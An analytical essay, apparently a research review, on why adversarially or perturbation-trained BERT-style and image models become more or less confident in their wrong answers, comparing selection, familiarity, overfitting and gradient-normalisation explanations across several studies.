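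The numeric prompt may also have been ambiguous. It asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, but the model had to give a number without first stating an answer. A 5 could mean the model was certain that the story leaves the matter open. The 80% is therefore weaker evidence of a false belief about the pencil than the answer "It is in the blue box" would be.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also identified 20 of the model's internal features associated with expressions of uncertainty and strengthened them on stories where the model had been wrongly certain. Tripling their strength corrected about 94% of the errors in the sentence setting. In the abstention setting, it turned 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know". In the numeric setting, only one of 241 scores dropped below 5. The model had given the 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those cases, so the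 change could do little to affect the answer.

The experiment tested one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems. They also don't apply to BERT, which cannot generate a statement of its confidence. But for the same model and stories, changing the prompts and the scoring raised the rate of apparent overconfidence from 14% to 80%.

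## Why the remaining errors could carry more confidence

Perturbed training might fix mainly low-confidence errors, which would raise the average confidence of the remaining errors even if the model became no more confident in any particular answer. Look-alike characters might also lower the confidence of a model that wasn't trained on them, in which case training on them would only restore its usual level. Or additional training might by itself raise confidence in both right and wrong answers.

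Which of these happened matters in practice. If training only removed uncertain errors, a confidence filter would let through no more errors than before. If extra training raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, fewer epochs might give the same accuracy while raising that confidence less.

The table shows the training data for the four BERT models in Wu and colleagues' plots. $N$ is the number of training examples in SQuAD. The amounts cover the two epochs in each setting and exclude the clean SQuAD training used to produce the downloaded checkpoint.

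| Training set | Clean examples | Altered examples | Total | Errors on altered test passages | Confidence on those errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2N$ | 0 | $2N$ | 4,028 | 0 to 1 |
| Half | $N$ | $N$ | $2N$ | 1,931 | 0 to 1 |
| Full | 0 | $2N$ | $2N$ | 1,856 | above 0.8 |
| Both | $2N$ | $2N$ | $4N$ | 2,176 | above 0.8 |

### Fixing the uncertain errors

Suppose a clean-trained model makes ten errors on altered passages, with confidence 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, an average of 0.66. If perturbed training corrects the five least confident answers and leaves the others unchanged, the average over the remaining errors rises to 0.91, even though the model is no more confident in any of them than before. A plot of the errors would also shrink from a wide scatter to a band above 0.8.

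Training may correct uncertain errors first because they need a smaller change in score. Suppose each passage has two candidate answers and confidence is the probability of the chosen one. A wrong answer with confidence 0.6 scores only 0.4 higher than the right answer, while one with confidence 0.95 scores 2.9 higher. If training raises the right answer's score by 1 in each case, the first error is corrected and the second remains, with confidence 0.87. Average confidence on errors rises from 0.78 to 0.87, even though the model's confidence in the remaining wrong answer has fallen.

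The half model's results are hard to explain by selection alone. The none model made 4,028 errors, the half model made 52% fewer, and the full model made 54% fewer. If removing about half the errors were enough to leave only confident ones, the half model's errors should also have had confidence above 0.8, but their confidence still ranged from 0 to 1.

Selection could still just about explain this comparison if the full model corrected every error the half model did, plus 75 more. Those 75, about 4% of the half model's errors, would have to include every error with confidence below 0.8. Seventy-five points would be enough to fill the range from 0 to 1.

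The both model's results are harder to explain by selection alone, in which training removes some errors and leaves the rest unchanged. The both model made 245 more errors than the half model, yet all of its errors had confidence above 0.8. Under selection alone, the half model must have corrected at least 245 confident errors that the both model kept, and kept uncertain errors that the both model corrected. The two models trained on the same mixture of clean and altered text, so there is no obvious reason for this difference. Selection alone would also require at least 2,176 of the none model's errors, or 54%, to have been above 0.8 already. Wu and colleagues did not publish that count.

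Near-ties are also evidence against selection as the explanation. When two spans have almost equal scores, small accidents of training decide which one the model picks, so any model should make some low-confidence errors. Correcting one model's errors does not prevent this, because the next model will get wrong some near-ties that the first happened to get right. If the full model had no errors below 0.8, near-ties must have become very rare, which suggests that the gaps between its scores had widened. Even then, we would expect a few near-ties among 1,856 errors, so "above 0.8" may describe the plot only approximately.

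### Comparing the models question by question

All four models answered the same test questions, so their answers can be compared question by question. Between the none model and the full model, an error is fixed if only the none model got the question wrong, persisting if both did, and new if only the full model did.

Wu and colleagues give an example from the ELMo model that shows why new errors matter. The question is "What was used by the West to justify control over eastern territories?", and the correct answer is "Orientalism". When the passage contained look-alike characters, the clean-trained model answered "here", while the half-trained model answered correctly. When the passage contained replaced words, the clean-trained model was right, but the half-trained model made a new error, answering "behaviourism identities".

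The published totals give only the number of errors fixed minus the number of new ones. That difference is 2,172 between training with no perturbed text and training with the full amount. Between half and the full amount it is 75, which could mean 75 errors fixed and no new ones, or 575 fixed and 500 new.

With the individual answers, the change in average confidence splits into parts. Let $A$ be the clean-trained model's average confidence on all its errors and $A'$ the retrained model's average on its own. On the persisting errors alone, let the two averages be $p$ and $p'$. Then

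$$A' - A = (p - A) + (p' - p) + (A' - p')$$

The term $p - A$ measures selection and is positive if the errors that remained had above-average confidence to begin with. The term $p' - p$ is the change in confidence on questions that both models got wrong, and $A' - p'$ is the effect of the new errors.

In an invented example, the clean-trained model makes 100 errors. Retraining fixes 60 with an average confidence of 0.5 and leaves 40 with an average of 0.8, so $A$ is 0.62. The retrained model has an average confidence of 0.85 on the remaining 40 and makes 10 new errors at 0.9, so $A'$ is 0.86. Selection accounts for 0.18 of the 0.24 rise, higher confidence on the same questions for 0.05, and new errors for 0.01. Three quarters of the rise comes from the errors that retraining fixed, so the two averages alone could exaggerate how much surer the model became of its mistakes.

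In this comparison, a model can get the same question wrong twice with different spans. Its confidence then refers to different answers, so those cases belong in a separate group. Two models trained in the same way also disagree on some questions by chance. Training the none model a second time would show how many fixed and new errors to expect when the training data doesn't change.

The calculation requires the confidence scores for individual questions but no further training. Wu and colleagues must have had these scores, since they plotted one for every error, but the paper reports only the plots.

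### Familiar input

A person does not notice a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, but Wu and colleagues point out that one changed character makes it a completely different word to a model. If look-alikes replace a quarter of all letters at random, about three quarters of five-letter words contain at least one. Many words in the question then no longer match their counterparts in the passage, so a model trained on clean text has little basis for choosing an answer, and low confidence is reasonable.

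Other damage to the text can have a similar effect, as deleting function words did in Shinoda and colleagues' experiment. Look-alike characters are ordinary input to a model trained on them, so its confidence may return to its level on clean text. The full model's plot would then show how BERT normally behaves when it is wrong, and the none model's plot would be the unusual one.

The error counts fit this account. The full model made 1,856 errors on altered text, only 7% more than the 1,732 the clean-trained model made on clean text. If accuracy almost returned to normal, confidence may have too.

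Wu and colleagues plotted confidence only for errors on altered text. They had counted the 1,732 baseline errors, so they had the model's answers and could have plotted confidence on those errors as a control. If it was also above 0.8, perturbed training would have restored BERT's usual confidence on errors without adding to it. If it ranged from 0 to 1, the full model would be more confident than usual, and familiarity could not be the whole explanation.

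The half model is also a problem for this explanation. SQuAD has more than 80,000 training examples, so the half model trained on over 40,000 altered ones, twice each. Its error count shows that look-alikes rarely misled it by then. If familiarity restored confidence as quickly as accuracy, the half model's plot should look like the full model's. Confidence might need more exposure than accuracy does, but then the extra exposure would be raising confidence without improving the answers much, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of longer training.

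A model's familiarity with perturbed text can also be quite narrow. Jia and Liang's retrained model did well on the distracting sentences it had trained on but improved little on a changed version of them. On unaltered passages its F1 score was 75.1, against 75.8 for the original model, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the weakness.

*Power in Numbers* (Marcus, 2024) repeated the experiment with a newer model, ELECTRA-Small, and distractors written by GPT-3.5. After training on passages with one distractor at the end, the model scored an F1 of 84.2 on test passages of the same kind. Its score was 34.4 with two distractors at the end and 24.1 with one at the start. Whenever the distractors came at the start, this model did worse than one that had never trained on distractors. It may have learned to reject the last sentence as a source of answers, which helps only when the distractor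 comes last.

More varied training helped. Models trained with four or five distractors per passage scored above 70 on most of Marcus's tests, including passages with several distractors at the start, a position not used in training. They still scored below 40 with a single distractor at the start, and Marcus could not explain why. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) had earlier generated more varied distractors for training and improved how their model handled relations between words, such as antonyms. Together, these changes raised F1 by 36.5% across many kinds of distractor.

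These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, so they show only that familiarity with one kind of alteration need not carry over to another. The same approach could test confidence. Wu and colleagues took their look-alikes from a fixed Unicode list, so a researcher could leave some out of training and use them only in the test. The full model's confidence should drop on these characters if it came from familiarity with the ones used in training, but stay high if the gaps between the model's scores had widened for all kinds of text.

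Training on perturbed text could also remove some confident errors while introducing others. A model might learn a narrow rule, such as never choosing the last sentence, and apply it with high confidence to passages where it gives the wrong answer.

### Training after the answer is right

During fine-tuning, BERT minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. This loss never quite reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it on a question long after the model starts answering correctly.

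Suppose a passage has two candidate answers, and the right one has a score $d$ points higher than the other. Its probability and the loss are

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\ln P$$

Increasing the gap from 2 to 4 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02.

A model can widen the gap on one question by learning something about that question or by scaling up all its scores. Scaling up widens the gap on every question, including those the model gets wrong. If the scores double, a wrong answer that led by 2 leads by 4, and the model's confidence in it rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

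Cross-entropy does penalise more confident errors. If the wrong answer scores higher, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02, an increase of 1.89. On a question the model gets right, the same change lowers the loss by only 0.11. If all gaps start at 2, doubling them therefore lowers the total loss only when the model answers more than about 95% of the questions correctly.

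A fine-tuned model may well pass that mark on its training questions and fall far short of it on new ones. The clean-trained BERT model got about 16% of the SQuAD test questions wrong even on clean passages, so wider gaps would have increased its loss there. But training lowers the loss on the training questions, whose answers the model has already seen. Starting from a checkpoint already trained on SQuAD would also have helped Wu and colleagues' models on those questions. The paper does not report accuracy on the training set, so whether they passed that mark is unknown.

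The both model fits this explanation well. It trained on the same mixture as the half model, but for twice as many parameter updates if the batch size was the same. It made 13% more errors than the half model, with higher confidence in them, so the additional training seems to have raised confidence without improving accuracy on altered text.

Guo and colleagues gave this account of overconfidence in 2017, noting that once an image classifier labels almost all its training pictures correctly, higher confidence can still reduce its training loss. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the expected calibration error was 4.85% for their five-layer network and 16.53% for their 110-layer one. They also tracked a version of the 110-layer network during training. In the later part, its error rate on test pictures dropped from 29% to 27%, but its loss on them rose because the probabilities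 it gave its labels got worse.

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) measured language models' average confidence on wrong answers. They trained RoBERTa and T5, a model that produces its answers as text, on sentiment analysis, topic classification and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Confidence on errors rose throughout training. Accuracy also rose at first, at a different rate, but then levelled off while confidence kept rising, which increased the calibration error. Larger models and models with more trainable parameters also tended to be more confident when wrong.

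These results explain how earlier work could have missed the problem. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) found BERT and RoBERTa to be calibrated on test data similar to their training data. Chen and colleagues reply that a highly accurate model can get a low calibration error by being confident about nearly everything. Their T5 model got 91% of Amazon reviews right with an average confidence of 96%, and its calibration error was about 5%. Its average confidence on the reviews it got wrong was still 82%.

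They also tried data augmentation with small random word edits, a mild form of perturbed training. The table shows average confidence on errors, in per cent, with and without the augmentation. The test texts had no such edits.

| Test set | T5, ordinary | T5, with edits | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: MNLI | 84.1 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 90.1 |
| Inference: HANS | 90.3 | 88.7 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
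| Inference: ANLI | 86.4 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment: Amazon | 82.1 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment: SST-5 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| Sentiment: SemEval | 69.9 | 76.4 | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| Toxicity: Civil | 82.1 | 85.8 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Toxicity: Hate Speech | 87.7 | 91.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Toxicity: Implicit Hate | 87.0 | 90.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 |

Confidence on errors went up in 13 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 3 percentage points for T5 and less than 1 for RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues conclude that augmentation left confidence on errors about the same and brought no substantial benefit. That seems fair for RoBERTa, but the increase for T5 is fairly consistent, even if it is small compared with the difference between Wu and colleagues' plots. The table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs.

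On MNLI, accuracy changed by only about 0.2 points for T5 and 0.1 for RoBERTa, so a fall in the number of errors cannot explain the rise in confidence, although the models may have made different errors. The test texts were already familiar to the ordinary models, so the edits did not raise confidence simply by making those texts familiar. An increase in fitting could still explain the rise. However, these models choose among a few labels, and their confidence is the probability of the chosen label, not an entropy score.

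### Recent studies of fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) is closer to the reading-comprehension case. It compares answers to SQuAD questions after one and ten epochs of fine-tuning. The average log-probability of the words in the answers rose with more epochs, and confidence scores based on these probabilities tended to rise more than the quality of the answers justified. In a considerable share of the mismatches, the score had changed although the answer's quality had not.

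The study follows individual examples, so this result cannot come from a change in which questions the model gets wrong. The result is the best evidence that longer fine-tuning can raise confidence on the same SQuAD questions. However, the study combines right and wrong answers, and ten epochs is a much longer range than the difference between the half and both models.

The study also measured confidence by how much a model's answers varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. After fine-tuning, this score was more likely to be too low than too high, so Wu and colleagues' models might not have shown the same pattern under a similar measure.

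In large language models, confidence shifts more during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into one that follows instructions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) asked several models 22,267 factual questions before and after this stage. Before post-training, each model made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors, and most wrong answers had low probabilities. Afterwards, errors clustered at confidence levels of 0.95 and above. The expected calibration error of one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

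This closely resembles the difference between the none and full plots, but post-training changes what a model is trained to do, often by using reinforcement learning to reward good responses. Further fitting to the same kind of example is therefore only one possible cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) proposes another, that instruction-tuned models are too confident when they assess their own answers. BERT does not assess its answers in a separate step, so that explanation does not directly apply to Wu and colleagues' experiment.

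A theoretical argument also counts against blaming cross-entropy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that language models trained with this loss, in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, will be calibrated under certain conditions. It makes no such prediction for models trained by reinforcement learning. The argument assumes that simple adjustments to the model no longer lower its loss. If a model's gaps were too wide for its accuracy, narrowing them would lower the loss, so training should already have narrowed them.

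The two-candidate example shows where this protection can fail. Training adjusts the gaps to the model's accuracy on its training questions. If that accuracy is close to 100% because the model has seen the same questions several times, the gaps will be too wide for new questions. If the model instead trains on a constant supply of new examples, there is much less room for its training accuracy to differ from its accuracy on new questions.

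Evidence from pretraining also suggests that longer training does not have to produce overconfidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, saved at different stages of pretraining. The models kept getting more accurate at predicting text, while their calibration error settled at a low level early on. In one test the error rose at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. This may be a sign of overfitting, but there were no later checkpoints to confirm it. Repetition of a small dataset is a more likely cause of overconfidence than longer training, and Wu and colleagues' models trained repeatedly on SQuAD.

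### What the four models can separate

The "half" and "full" models trained for the same number of updates, so longer training cannot explain why the "full" model's errors were more confident. The "half" and "both" models trained on the same mixture, so the share of altered text cannot explain the difference between them. Neither the amount of training nor the share of altered text alone explains all four plots.

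The number of altered training examples fits the results for all four models. The "full" and "both" models each trained on $2N$ altered examples, the "half" model on $N$, and the "none" model on none. Confidence on errors may therefore depend on how much altered text a model has trained on, even after more of it stops improving accuracy. Wu and colleagues observe that, once the training data includes some perturbed text, the amount makes little difference to accuracy. Chance and other explanations remain possible.

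This pattern does not distinguish familiarity from fitting, because each additional altered example increases both. Selection may also have contributed, although it does not fully explain the higher confidence. The none model made more than 2,000 errors that the full model did not. If most of those errors were low-confidence, removing them would by itself have raised the average confidence of the remaining errors.

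Two more training runs would help test whether the amount of altered text determines confidence on errors. Training the half model for four epochs would give it $2N$ altered and $2N$ clean examples, the same amounts as the both model. Training the full model for one epoch would reduce its altered examples to $N$. If it does, the half model's confidence in its errors should rise above 0.8, and the full model's should spread out.

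Tests on clean passages could separate familiarity from fitting. If the "full" and "both" models were also more confident in their errors on these passages than the clean-trained model was in its 1,732 errors, the look-alike characters could not be responsible, since the passages would contain none. If the models were all equally confident in their clean-text errors, a return to normal would become the most likely explanation of the plots.

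## What adversarial training does to confidence in other experiments

Other researchers have measured confidence on unaltered inputs after adversarial training, but in text and image classification rather than reading comprehension. The usual methods left average confidence almost unchanged in text classification. In image classification, adversarially trained models were less confident in their errors than ordinary models were.

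These results are not directly comparable, because the studies averaged confidence over different sets of answers. When a model is accurate, an average over all its answers mostly reflects the correct ones, so it can stay level even if confidence in the errors changes. An average over attacked inputs covers examples that a search altered to mislead one particular model, so each model is tested on different text or images.

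### Average confidence in text classifiers

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to label film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. They used about 8,500 reviews for training and 1,070 for testing, and averaged their results over three training runs. Two of their adversarial training methods, PGD and ASCC, search the space of word vectors at each step. ASCC limits its search to the region between the vectors of a word's synonyms.

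They measured the average probability of the chosen label on clean reviews and on reviews altered by PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They did not separate right answers from wrong ones, but the averages on clean reviews set a minimum for the average confidence on errors. The ordinary model averaged 97.1% confidence and got 11% of the reviews wrong. Even if its confidence was 100% on every right answer, so that the whole 2.9-point shortfall came from errors, its confidence on errors would still average about 74%. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each model. All figures are percentages.

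| Training | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked | Minimum average confidence on clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 97.1 | 86.0 | 74 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 79 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 97.5 | 87.0 | 80 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.6 | 99.96 | 99.93 | 99.6 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.6 | 99.96 | 99.90 | 99.6 |
| ASCC, normalised gradients | 87.8 | 99.97 | 99.92 | 99.7 |

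PGD and ASCC raised average confidence by about half a point on clean text and one point on attacked text. These increases are only about one to two times the standard deviation between runs. Confidence on errors could have changed by more, since the 74% figure for the ordinary model is only a lower bound and the true figure could be 75% or 95%.

The averages for attacked reviews are harder to interpret, because an attack of this kind stops as soon as the label changes. A successful attack therefore usually produces a review near the point where the model switches answers, where confidence tends to be lower. The ordinary model labelled only 20% of attacked reviews correctly, so its average confidence of 86% mostly reflects errors. But the attack selected for errors that were easy to cause, unlike Wu, Arendt and Volkova's random replacement of characters.

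### Normalised gradients

The large increase in confidence came from normalising the gradient during training. The gradient, computed at each update, gives both the direction in which to change the parameters and how steeply the loss falls in that direction. Normalising it keeps the direction and discards the steepness. Raina and colleagues noticed the increase with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that normalises gradients and gave an average confidence of 99.97% on clean reviews.

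They then removed the normalisation from DDi-AT, and average confidence fell to 97.0%. When they replaced it with gradient clipping, which shrinks only unusually large gradients, the average was 97.2%. Adding normalisation to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised confidence from 97.1% to 99.96%. The normalisation therefore caused the increase, which did not require adversarial examples.

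A likely reason is that normalisation gives every batch of training examples the same weight. A batch the model already labels correctly normally produces a small gradient, because little loss remains. After normalisation, it changes the parameters as much as a batch full of errors, so training keeps widening the gaps between scores on examples the model has already learned.

This is strong evidence that fitting alone can make a text classifier more confident in its errors. Accuracy on clean reviews changed by less than half a point, but average confidence on errors must have been at least 99.6%. A study comparing training methods that changed the altered examples and the normalisation together could easily attribute the increase in confidence to the wrong one.

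### How extreme confidence hides errors from an attack

Many attacks on text use the model's confidence to decide what to change. They remove or replace each word in turn, measure how far confidence in the current answer falls, and start with the words that caused the largest drops. If confidence hardly changes whichever word is altered, the attack has little basis for choosing which words to change.

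Suppose the right label scores 4 points higher than the wrong one, and removing a word reduces the gap to 3. Confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.953, so the attack can identify the word as important. If all the scores are ten times larger, the gap falls from 40 to 30, but single-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 in both cases, and the word appears to have no effect.

Raina and colleagues tested this by multiplying an ordinary model's scores by a large constant. This left its answers unchanged on every possible input, so the model was no more robust than before. But its accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, rose from 20.1% to 65.6%. For each of two attacks, they also compared how it ranked the words of a review by importance with and without the larger scores. The average rank correlation was only 0.28 for one attack and 0.29 for the other, where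 1 would mean identical rankings.

To check whether a model was really robust, they divided its scores by a constant chosen to make its probabilities fit the right labels on separate validation data. They altered reviews to attack this calibrated copy, then gave the altered reviews to the original model. Dividing the scores doesn't change which label the model chooses, so the original misclassifies any review that the copy misclassifies. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

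| Model | Clean text | DeepWordBug on the model itself | DeepWordBug on a calibrated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, scores multiplied | 89.0 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.6 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| DDi-AT | 87.9 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.6 | 67.0 | 25.7 |
| ASCC, normalised gradients | 87.8 | 67.4 | 26.8 |

Nearly all the apparent robustness disappeared. PGD and ASCC still beat the ordinary model by about six points, the same margin as without normalised gradients. The pattern also held for BERT and RoBERTa, and on two other datasets. On news articles, multiplying the scores raised the ordinary model's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 46% to 88%.

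Extreme underconfidence can also make an attack less effective. When Raina and colleagues shrank the scores until average confidence was 50.00007%, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2%. Calibrating the copy in the usual way barely changed this. They had to search directly for the constant that made the attack most effective, which brought accuracy down to 22.0%.

Masking of this sort cannot explain the fall in errors in Wu, Arendt and Volkova's main experiment. They altered a fixed proportion of characters or words without using the model, so its confidence did not affect the test passages. Masking could matter in their separate paraphrasing trial, which used the model's confidence to find influential words. Repeating that trial on a much more confident model would require the temperature check.

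### Higher temperatures during training

Raina and colleagues also found that larger score gaps accompanied a real gain in robustness in one case. They divided the model's scores by 200 during training, so the model had to learn larger gaps between scores to reach the same probabilities. When they removed the division at test time, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 67.2%. After the temperature check it was 35.2%, compared with 21.1% for a model trained in the same way without the division. Accuracy on clean text fell by one point.

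Raina and colleagues suggest that an attack has to change a model's scores more when the scores are further apart. This cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying an ordinary model's scores also pushes them apart but produced almost no real gain. Training at the higher temperature must have changed how the model responds to words, not just the scale of its scores. Raina and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

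The benefit also depended on the data. With all 96,000 training articles in the news dataset, a temperature of 20 reduced accuracy under DeepWordBug from 39.1% to 34.6%. With 10,000 articles, a temperature of 10 raised it from 40.5% to 46.5%. Large score gaps therefore don't reliably indicate either robustness or a lack of it.

### The closest match to perturbed training

One of Raina and colleagues' models is much closer to Wu, Arendt and Volkova's than the others are. Its training data combined the clean reviews with copies altered by DeepWordBug, which doubled the number of examples and training steps, as in the "both" setting. The alterations were again to characters, but they were selected to mislead an ordinary model.

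Raina and colleagues do not report this model's confidence on clean text, attacked text or errors, and the temperature check provides only indirect evidence. The model's accuracy under DeepWordBug was 37.4% before the check and 37.5% after it, so its confidence was probably not extreme enough to interfere with the attack. But the ordinary model's accuracy did not change either, even though its average confidence was eight points above its accuracy. The check could therefore easily miss a moderate increase in confidence, which the reading-comprehension result would suggest.

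Training mainly improved accuracy against the attack it used, DeepWordBug. On film reviews, accuracy rose by 17 points under DeepWordBug but by 3 to 6 points under three word-level attacks. On tweets labelled with one of six emotions, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 29.5% under DeepWordBug but fell from 11.8% to 9.3% under PWWS. Training reading-comprehension models on distracting sentences has similarly narrow benefits.

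### Confidence on errors in image classifiers

Researchers have directly measured how confident image classifiers are in their errors. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 adversarially trained classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained models of the same architectures. Most classify images from CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the others classify images from CIFAR100 or the larger images of ImageNet.

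The researchers measured each model's average confidence separately on right and wrong answers, for clean images and for images altered by two attacks, PGD and Squares. On images, PGD changes the pixels by following the gradient, and many of the models had been trained on it. Squares doesn't use the gradient and makes random changes within a fixed limit until the predicted label changes. The researchers use "overconfidence" to mean average confidence on wrong answers, which is also what the 2021 reading-comprehension plots show.

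The adversarially trained models were consistently less confident in their errors, even on clean images, but they were also less confident in their right answers. Under PGD, ordinary CIFAR10 models tended to be more confident when wrong than when right, so a confidence filter would have favoured their errors. The adversarially trained models were still more confident when right. Grabinski and colleagues plot these results but don't give numerical values for the average confidence on errors.

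Lower confidence on errors did not always mean better calibration. If $o$ is average confidence on wrong answers, $u$ is the average shortfall from 1 on right answers, and $a$ is accuracy, then

$$\text{average confidence} - a = o(1-a) - u\,a$$

An adversarially trained classifier can be less confident in its errors than an ordinary one and still be worse calibrated. In an invented example, an ordinary classifier is right 95% of the time, with confidence 0.99 on right answers and 0.80 on errors, so its average confidence is about 3 points above its accuracy. An adversarially trained one is right 85% of the time, with confidence 0.75 on right answers and 0.45 on errors, so its average confidence is about 15 points below its accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

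The separate averages for right and wrong answers are better evidence than the calibration errors they report, although the calibration errors look more decisive. On clean CIFAR10 images, the mean calibration error is 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. But ordinary CIFAR10 classifiers are usually more than 90% accurate, and a model that is both highly accurate and highly confident cannot have a gap of 0.67 between its accuracy and its confidence. The figure must measure something other than the usual expected calibration error. Raina and colleagues similarly report an error of 48.8% for their ordinary text model, although its average confidence and accuracy on clean reviews allow at most 14%.

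Adversarial training also didn't generally make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On clean images, confidence did this about equally well in adversarially and normally trained models. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that the same was true for Squares and for common corruptions such as bad weather. The adversarially trained models had a clear advantage under PGD, and the researchers suspect that these models had overfitted to the attacks used in training.

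An important weakness of the comparison is that some of the adversarially trained models had learned from additional images and their ordinary counterparts had not, so the extra data could account for part of the difference in confidence. Changes to a network's architecture, either in how it reduces the size of an image or in the function its units apply, were also associated with a clearer separation between confidence on right and wrong answers. However, only one of the leaderboard models used an unusual function.

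### Why the results for images and text might differ

Worst-case search may limit a model's confidence in a way that fixed noise does not. Whenever the model gives an answer high confidence, the search looks for a change that makes the answer wrong. A strong search can therefore keep accuracy on the altered training images below the level at which widening the gaps between scores reduces the loss (about 95% in the earlier example with two candidates). With a fixed set of altered passages, the model can learn the answers and then keep widening the gaps.

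But PGD and ASCC also searched at every training step, and they did not lower the text classifiers' confidence. Their searches among word vectors may have been too weak, since PGD raised accuracy under DeepWordBug only from 20% to 26%.

Another of Raina and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. When DDi-AT used three search steps per example, its accuracy under DeepWordBug fell from 66.7% to 22.9% after the temperature check. With seven steps, it fell from 44.5% to 30.9%. When they also increased the number of altered examples per update from three to five, it fell from 35.0% to 31.6%. A stronger search therefore gave more real robustness and much less of the false robustness that extreme confidence creates. They do not report confidence for these versions, and the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points in one case. Still, the pattern is what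 one would expect if a stronger search held confidence down.

The adversarially trained image models also lost accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues found that ordinary models could be more accurate both on clean images and under Squares. Some of the lower confidence may reflect this lower accuracy, since a model that has learned its task less completely should be less confident. PGD lowered the text classifier's accuracy on clean reviews by less than one point. In the reading-comprehension experiment, training on look-alike characters restored most of the accuracy lost to them.

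The models' starting points also differ, because DeBERTa and BERT had learned from large amounts of text before researchers trained them on the task. A film-review classifier has only two labels, so its confidence cannot fall below 50%, while a CIFAR10 classifier's can fall to 10%. The absence of a search is probably the most relevant of these differences to Wu, Arendt and Volkova's result, so the image results give little reason to expect lower confidence from their "full" and "both" models.

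### Retraining on edited Wikipedia passages

In a 2025 study of Wikipedia edits, Yulong Wu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the 2021 plots, retrained their models with extra data. They added 5,262 passages and about 22,000 questions for the first version of SQuAD, and 5,311 passages and about 33,000 questions for the second.

The table shows F1 scores before and after retraining. "Edited" refers to difficult edited passages and "original" to the same passages before the edit.

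| Model | SQuAD 1.1, edited | SQuAD 1.1, original | SQuAD 2.0, edited | SQuAD 2.0, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 47.6 to 51.9 | 70.5 to 63.4 | 43.3 to 45.5 | 59.1 to 55.4 |
| BERT, large | 70.2 to 67.5 | 83.7 to 80.1 | 55.0 to 59.5 | 68.4 to 69.3 |
| SpanBERT, large | 74.8 to 76.1 | 88.2 to 86.6 | 65.0 to 67.1 | 80.7 to 80.0 |
| RoBERTa, large | 79.5 to 76.5 | 90.2 to 87.2 | 68.5 to 71.8 | 84.3 to 82.7 |
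| ALBERT, xxlarge | 78.8 to 81.1 | 89.6 to 90.9 | 69.6 to 72.8 | 86.1 to 84.1 |
| DeBERTa, large | 78.5 to 81.5 | 92.5 to 91.8 | 73.0 to 74.5 | 86.7 to 85.1 |

Scores on edited passages rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, by 1 to 5 points, and scores on the original passages fell in ten. The researchers measure robustness by the relative drop from the original score to the edited one, which makes the benefit look larger. For DistilBERT on SQuAD 1.1, the drop shrank from 32% to 18%, but the score on edited passages rose by 4 points while the score on the originals fell by 7. By the same measure, the large BERT model became slightly more robust on SQuAD 1.1 even though it did worse on both the original and edited passages.

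Some of the gain may also come from the choice of questions. The researchers searched for questions that models of this type answered correctly before an edit and wrongly after it. A new training run could do better on those questions by chance, even with unchanged training data. The sets are small, with 234 questions for SQuAD 1.1 and 442 for SQuAD 2.0. On a broader set of edited passages, no model's overall F1 score fell by more than about 1.5%.

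The study reports no confidence scores, but its edits would be useful for testing whether familiarity with a particular alteration makes models more confident in their errors. Editors correct grammar, add detail, update facts and sometimes vandalise an article, so a model cannot learn to reverse one kind of substitution. If retraining on such varied edits also raised confidence in the remaining errors, familiarity would be a less likely cause.

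### Attacks on stated confidence

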